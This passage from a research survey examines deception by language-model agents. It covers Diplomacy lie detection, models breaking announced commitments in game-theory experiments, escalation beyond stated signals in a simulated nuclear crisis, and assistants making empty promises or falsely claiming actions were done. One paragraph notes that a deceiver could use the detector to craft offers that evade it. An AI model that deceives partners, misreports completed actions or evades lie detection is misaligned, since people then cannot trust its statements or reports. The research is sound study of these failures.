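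Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector, CTRL-D, on the idea that a deceptive offer is often too good to be true. It translates a message into proposed orders, then uses Cicero's value function to ask what would happen if each side did or didn't follow them. Let u be a player's expected result, with the recipient's action written first. The recipient i had its own plan, a_i, and the sender j asks for â_i while promising â_j. The sender might actually play a_j. CTRL-D computes three values:

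- Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j). This is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender is honest.
- Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j). This is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender betrays it.
- Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j). This is what a treacherous sender gains because the recipient accepted.

Suppose Germany asks England to support a German fleet into Sweden. In this example, which uses invented values, England expects 18 percent if both follow the proposal and 15 percent if only Germany does.

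| What Germany might really do | England's result if it accepts | Germany's result if England accepts | Germany's result if England refuses | Bait | Switch | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Norway | 9% | 22% | 14% | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Defend Denmark | 14% | 16% | 16% | 3 | 4 | 0 |

England would lose something in both cases, but only the attacker profits from England's trust. Germany would do just as well defending Denmark if England had never agreed to anything. Edge could therefore also help England decide, after a breach, whether it was probably deceived or merely let down. Nobody has tested it for that purpose, and a low Edge wouldn't excuse Germany for failing to send a warning.

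### How well detection works

CTRL-D feeds the three values and a numerical summary of the message's wording into a small neural network that classifies the message as a lie or not. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on 344 messages whose proposals experts had annotated and 1,500 more that a program had translated, then tested it on 1,000 others, of which 80 were lies. They compared it with the older detector by Peskov and colleagues and with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they prompted in two ways. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that were right) and recall (the share of lies caught).

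| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, asked directly whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama, comparing the proposal with orders Cicero predicts | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Peskov and colleagues' detector | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with proposals translated by people | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |

When asked directly, Llama called 45.5 percent of all messages deceptive, too many to be useful to a player. It tended to treat any difference between a proposal and Cicero's predicted orders as deceit, although a player usually has many reasonable moves. The model is small by current standards, so its scores are weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

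CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, and 19 were lies. With so few flags, its true precision could be anywhere from about 75 percent to nearly 100. A flag is good reason to refuse an offer, but a missing flag is little reassurance, since 61 of the 980 unflagged messages were lies, or 6.2 percent, compared with 8 percent of all messages. The detector missed about three in four lies, which is far short of Wongkamjan and colleagues' aim of catching as many as possible so that a warning would make players stop and think.

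CTRL-D missed 61 lies, 41 of which proposed no explicit move, so there was nothing to feed into the value function. Its only false alarm is more worrying for anyone who wants to punish on suspicion. Germany had promised not to interfere with a Russian maneuver and kept its promise, though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. CTRL-D detects the temptation to betray, so an honest agent that resists it can look just like a liar until the orders are revealed. England can reasonably respond to a flag by guarding Norway, but it should wait for an actual breach before imposing sanctions.

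The detector did less well on Meta's much larger collection of games, where it flagged 1.4 percent of messages and human reviewers agreed with 72.7 percent of the flags. This second figure measures something different, because the senders had not labeled these messages. The reviewers instead compared each promise with the sender's final orders, so they would have counted an honest change of plan as deception and an insincere promise that the sender ended up keeping as a false alarm.

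*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that relies more on the wording of messages. It combines a fixed language model's summary of each message with counts of features such as pronouns and hedging words, plus basic facts about the game. It was trained on the assumption that messages not marked as lies might include some lies. It has only 1,345 adjustable parameters and reached a macro F1 of 0.60 on Peskov and colleagues' messages, compared with 0.55 for the best of six alternatives. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for lies and for truthful messages, and a high score for truthful messages is easy to get because most messages are truthful. If PU-Lie scored 0.95 on truthful messages, its F1 on lies would be only 0.25. CTRL-D's macro F1 works out at about 0.67, though on a different sample.

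A planning agent could also use such a detector on its own messages. Before sending an honest offer, it could compute Bait, Switch and Edge to learn whether the offer will look suspicious and need reassurance. A deviator could run the same calculation to find the offers least likely to raise an alarm, or it could avoid naming any move and talk only of friendship.

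## Do language-model agents do what they announce?

DeepMind's deviators broke contracts because their programmers gave them a rule for doing so. Nobody writes such a rule into a language model, so researchers have to test whether a model does what it announces. In experiments published in 2026, the results varied enormously from game to game, even for a single model.

### Announcements the models did not choose

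*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six well-known games. Each game lasted one round and had three to five players, including the model. The researchers told the model which action it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual action and a brief reason.

| Game | Each player chooses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
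| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish | The dish is worth 5 or 10 and costs 2 or 8, but the players split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | To go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | To volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0; the others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the Commons | To catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, unless the total exceeds three fish per player and the lake collapses |
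| Public Goods | To give away 0 to 5 of five tokens | The gifts grow by half, and all players share them equally |
| Weakest Link | An effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice one's own |

On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. It was between 54 and 67 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

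Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. The announcements didn't reflect any plan of the models', so they were neither sincere nor insincere, though Shi and colleagues call every departure from them a lie. The 56.6 percent therefore doesn't measure how often models break their own promises. The researchers think a model that departs from an assigned commitment would probably depart from its own too, but an agent that writes its own announcements can choose ones it is likely to keep.

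The researchers paired every announcement the model could have made with every relevant combination of the others' announcements. An agent that ignored its own announcement would therefore depart from it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times in six in the three games with six options. That averages 66.7 percent, which is GPT-5-mini's rate at every group size. The rate for the nine models together was only ten points lower, so the assigned announcement seems to have had little influence on most of them.

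### Who gains from a breach?

Shi and colleagues sorted the breaches by who gained from them. They compared the result of each breach with what would have happened if the model had done what it announced, assuming in both cases that everyone else did what they had announced.

| Type of breach | The model's payoff | The group's result | How often models took the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | No worse | 72.9% |
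| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No better | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No better | No better | 19.3% |

The last column counts only scenarios that offered a breach of that type, so the figures don't add up to 100.

In one fishing scenario, three players share a lake that can supply nine fish. The model has supposedly announced a catch of two, and the others have announced four each. If all three do as announced, they take ten fish, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and all three players get fish, which is a win-win breach. If it catches none, the lake survives but only the others get fish, which is an altruistic breach.

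In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, by contrast, every profitable breach harms the group. Some "sabotage" may also be a failed gamble. A player who withdraws an offer to volunteer gains 1 if someone else volunteers, but if nobody does, everyone loses 5.

The sorting uses only the payoffs of a single round. England might welcome a breach that left it better off, but it would still learn not to base its plans on what Germany says.

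Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasons given for 20,428 breaches. In about half, the agent never mentioned the announcement, though this share ranged from 19 percent for Qwen3-235B to 83 percent for GPT-5-mini. In about 16 percent, the agent openly described breaking its word or reasoned about the announcement as strategy. They conclude that most breaches look more like unreflective optimization than deliberate deception.

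An omission from the stated reasoning is weak evidence of that, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning". The stated reasons also don't always match the actions. In one case, Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish and argued for keeping to that, but its recorded catch was five. The recorded action was the most common of five attempts, so the explanation may come from a different attempt.

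### When models write their own announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, published in July, Shi and colleagues let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games for ten rounds. Before announcing, each agent wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would say. The agents announced in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.

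Let p be the planned action, m the announced one and a the final one. The premeditation rate is

PR = (cases where a ≠ m and m ≠ p) / (cases where a ≠ m).

The formula divides the number of broken announcements that already differed from the private plan by the number of all broken announcements. Shi and colleagues add in the text that the final action must follow the plan. With two options it always does in these cases, but with more options an agent could plan to catch three fish, announce two and catch five. The formula would count that breach as premeditated, even though it doesn't fit their description.

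GPT-5.2's results in two of the games show how different the four possible patterns can look.

| Pattern | Announcement matched plan? | Action matched announcement? | Diner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | Yes | Yes | 3.3% | 52.4% |
| Planned to deceive, then did as announced | No | Yes | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Impulsive deviation | Yes | No | 0.1% | 27.9% |
| Premeditated deviation | No | No | 96.6% | 1.3% |

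In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 almost always planned its breach in advance. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5 percent of its breaches were premeditated, and nearly all the others followed a sincere announcement. An agent may sincerely offer to volunteer, then hear enough other offers to think its own unnecessary. This is the closest these games come to Germany's switch from Sweden to Denmark. Withdrawing the offer is also risky, because several agents may reason the same way. GPT-5.2's agents had an average payoff of −0.73, whereas a group with exactly one volunteer averages 0.8.

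Agents that changed their plans after the announcements couldn't warn anyone, because there was no further round of messages before they acted. The experiment therefore tests whether announcements were sincere and whether agents kept to them, but not whether agents would have told the others about a change of plan.

The next table shows how often each model broke its announcements when it played with copies of itself. The brackets give the percentage of those breaches that were premeditated.

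| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

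Overall, about 79 percent of the breaches were premeditated. No model broke its announcements at a rate consistent enough for a partner to predict its behavior in a new game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke more than half of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma but kept all 1,000 in Weakest Link, where its agents all made the maximum effort and had nothing to gain by doing less.

### Ten rounds of experience

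Many of the highest rates of broken announcements come from the first round, before the agents had seen any results. In three of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 broke 95 to 100 percent of its announcements in the first round and far fewer in later rounds. A one-round test would have made it look much less reliable than it was over ten rounds.

| Model and game | Announcements broken, first round → last | Average payoff, first round → last |
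|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Public Goods | 100% → 8% | 5.00 → 6.07 |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97% → 5% | 5.12 → 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% → 21% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Weakest Link | 72% → 10% | 2.08 → 2.65 |
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% → 92% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% → 33% | −0.12 → −1.53 |

Agents can become more truthful without becoming more cooperative. In Public Goods, each player gets 5 if nobody gives anything and 7.5 if everyone gives everything. Claude's agents learned to give more and to announce their gifts accurately. GPT-5.2's agents also learned to announce their gifts accurately, but by the end they were giving almost nothing.

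After each round, the agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5, and they saw these ratings when they planned the next round. Among Claude's agents in Public Goods, average trust rose from 1.00 to 4.19 as they broke fewer announcements. GPT-5.2's agents in the Diner's Dilemma, who kept breaking theirs, rated their trust in one another at 1.17 on average.

Agents could come to trust an agent that didn't treat them well. When one GPT-5.2 agent dined with four Claude agents, everyone ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 per round. The Claude agents' average trust in the GPT-5.2 agent still rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five. They had learned that they could believe its announcements, even though it never did them a favor.

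### Llama's reversed announcements

GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke nearly all their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2's agents almost always announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and they earned 2 each. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish but almost always ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, just under the 3 that each player gets when everyone orders the cheap dish.

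Llama's announcements were insincere, since the agents' private plans already named the cheap dish, but the agents didn't use them to take advantage of anyone. A partner who knew the pattern could even have used the announcements to predict what the agents would do, because an announcement that is wrong 98 percent of the time is almost as informative as one that is right that often. Llama's own agents didn't come to trust one another through this pattern, and gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 even though they cooperated almost perfectly.

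The habit sometimes did harm. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, about 98 percent of Llama's agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did, and all of them lost 5. In the El Farol game, they said they would go to the bar but nearly always stayed home. They earned almost nothing, although two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each.

Shi and colleagues don't establish why Llama did this. The results show that a high rate of broken announcements doesn't reveal whether an agent is exploiting its partners.

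### When models read announcements differently

The July experiment also put different models in the same group. In the Diner's Dilemma, this produced large differences in payoff. The table gives averages for groups in which the lone agent announced first.

| Group | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
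| One GPT-5.2, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One GPT-5.2, four Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to a difference in how the models interpreted announcements. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, as though the announcements were binding. GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved as though they were not and ordered the expensive dish, leaving Llama to pay part of their bill. The gaps between the models appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after it had heard everyone else, increased its losses.

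Llama's habits offer a simpler explanation for its losses. Among its own copies, it ordered the cheap dish almost every time, whatever they announced. An agent that did the same among GPT-5.2 or Claude agents would lose even if it believed none of their announcements. The study's measure of compliance, which checks whether an agent's action matches what another agent announced, doesn't show which explanation is right. Llama's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55 percent of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcements 80 percent of the time. If Llama were the one treating announcements as binding, one would expect its rate to be the higher of the two.

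The pattern also had exceptions. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than the others, which neither explanation predicts. A gap in payoffs also need not come from exploitation. In the El Farol game, one Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 7.40, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Claude agent benefited from going to the bar because the others kept staying home, and its going did not lower their payoffs.

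When agents from different companies are combined, "I will" may not mean the same thing to all of them. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether telling the agents how to treat announcements would remove these differences.

### Does a written plan show what drives the choice?

The premeditation rate is based on private plans that the models wrote when asked. Shi and colleagues warn that such plans may not reflect the computation that leads to an action, and they describe the premeditation as self-reported.

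The prompts may also have made planned deception more common. Each agent was instructed to maximize its own outcome, then asked separately what it planned to do and what it would say, which suggests that the answers could differ. The agent saw its plan again when it made its announcement and when it chose its action, so it may have followed a plan such as "announce cheap, order expensive" partly because the text was in front of it.

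The plan is still better evidence of the agent's motives than a guess, because it existed before the breach. A researcher who finds "announce cheap, order expensive" in a plan written before the announcement can rule out that the agent changed its mind later. The Conditional Deviator would leave no such plan to find.

### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

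The models' actions matched their signals about 70 percent of the time. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude became less reliable as the stakes rose. At low stakes, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear, 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. A rival that trusted Claude because of its record would have been wrong when the stakes were highest. The Learned Deviator posed the same risk, since it kept its contracts until late in the game.

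These mismatches can't be honest changes of mind, because each model chose its signal and its action in the same step. A mismatch could also be accidental, because the simulation had a small probability of replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one, and it revealed this only to that model.

One such accident occurred in a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GPT-5.2 signaled an attack at level 350 on Payne's scale but acted at only 80. On the next and final turn, it signaled and chose 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, but the accident raised the action to 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for not doing what it says, but the accident caused the final mismatch between signal and action. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because of GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs. It couldn't take the new signal into account because each side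 made its forecast and choices before seeing the other's signal for that turn.

The models also misjudged why a rival's actions didn't match its signals. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of exceeding its signals to "poor self-calibration", but Claude's own reasoning described deliberate escalation. Truthful signals didn't reliably help or hurt a model's results. GPT-5.2 signaled restraint and then showed it in its four games without a deadline, and lost them all, but Gemini, the least consistent of the three models, won only four of its 12 games overall.

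### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chat assistant can also break a promise without having a rival or changing its plan. If it runs only when the user sends a message, its statement "I'll remind you tomorrow" is false from the start. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. Such a promise doesn't match any plan in the sense used here, because the assistant would do nothing if left alone.

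They give three reasons why a promise can be empty. The assistant may lack the ability, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool. It may not be running at the promised time. Or it may promise something on behalf of someone it cannot ask, such as a callback from a colleague.

The four small models in the main tests were Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. Their failure rate without tools was 45.9 percent. Empty commitments made up 37.2 percentage points of that, and false reports of something already done, such as "Reminder set", made up the other 8.7. Qwen3.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5 percent, and Ministral had the highest, at 59.7 percent.

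These rates depend on the requests and on the automated checker. Tang and colleagues wrote about half of the requests themselves. On requests drawn from real commands to voice assistants, the models failed 26.2 percent of the time. The checker also flagged some replies that human readers considered honest. Even after allowing for all such errors, the researchers estimated an overall rate of at least 31.5 percent.

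The easiest remedy was to tell the models the facts, for instance that they ran only when the user sent a message. That cut failures from 45.9 to 25.0 percent when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Models with a scheduler sometimes made a promise they could have kept but never set the reminder. This happened with 7.6 percent of the promises that needed a call to the scheduler, excluding replies in which the model was still asking the user for details.

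GPT-6.1 Sol did far better. Telling it how it ran cut its failures without tools from 4.4 to 1.7 percent, and it never falsely reported an action as done in 5,860 replies. It usually declined openly or asked a question first. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded its own replies in this study, but the gap is so large that self-grading probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Remedies, and what newer models do

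Neither study by Shi and colleagues tested a remedy. Both suggest penalties for broken announcements as a next step, and the April paper also suggests tracking promises. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, whose ledger of promises appeared earlier. That paper covers GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and three smaller models.

In that experiment, an assistant in a company chat has promised Alice to do something, such as book a room once the agenda is final. As in the April study, the researchers wrote the promise themselves. When nobody canceled it, GPT-6 Luna still failed to carry it out in 36 percent of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 31 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 17 percent, probably because in one task in six the request left out the text to be posted and the model asked for it.

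The larger models were more likely to drop a promise when a third party told them to. When a colleague of Alice's told the assistant to forget the booking, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83 percent of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89 percent, mostly without asking Alice. When her manager gave the instruction, the figures were 100 and 97 percent. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* compares this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whoever is speaking. If negotiating agents behaved this way, France could get Germany to drop a promise to England just by asking.

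A paragraph of instructions fixed most of this. They allowed only the person who made a request, or someone that person had named, to cancel it. With them, the share of fully correct responses rose from 50 to 81 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 35 to 63 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Luna reached only 49 percent with the instructions, but 83 percent when it also kept a ledger. Keeping a ledger without the instructions could do harm, because the five models that did so recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42 to 85 percent of runs and then acted on those entries.

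The same experiment offers a rare test of whether agents tell the people relying on them that a plan has changed. In some runs, Alice had named a colleague to decide for her, and the colleague canceled the booking. The assistant was right to drop the task, but Alice might still have been expecting a room.

| Model | Told Alice, without instructions | Told Alice, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 88% |
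| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 19% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4% | 16% |

The instructions explicitly required the assistant to tell Alice about the cancellation. She could also have read it in the shared chat, so saying nothing was less serious than it would be for Germany. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol never told Alice about a valid cancellation unless the instructions required it, even though it hardly ever carried out a promise after one.

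Agents that work alone for long periods can also disclose a change of plan in their final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such an agent's stated plan, the log of its actions, and its final report to the user. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log, so the log can show that the agent dropped a plan even when a user could not tell from the report.
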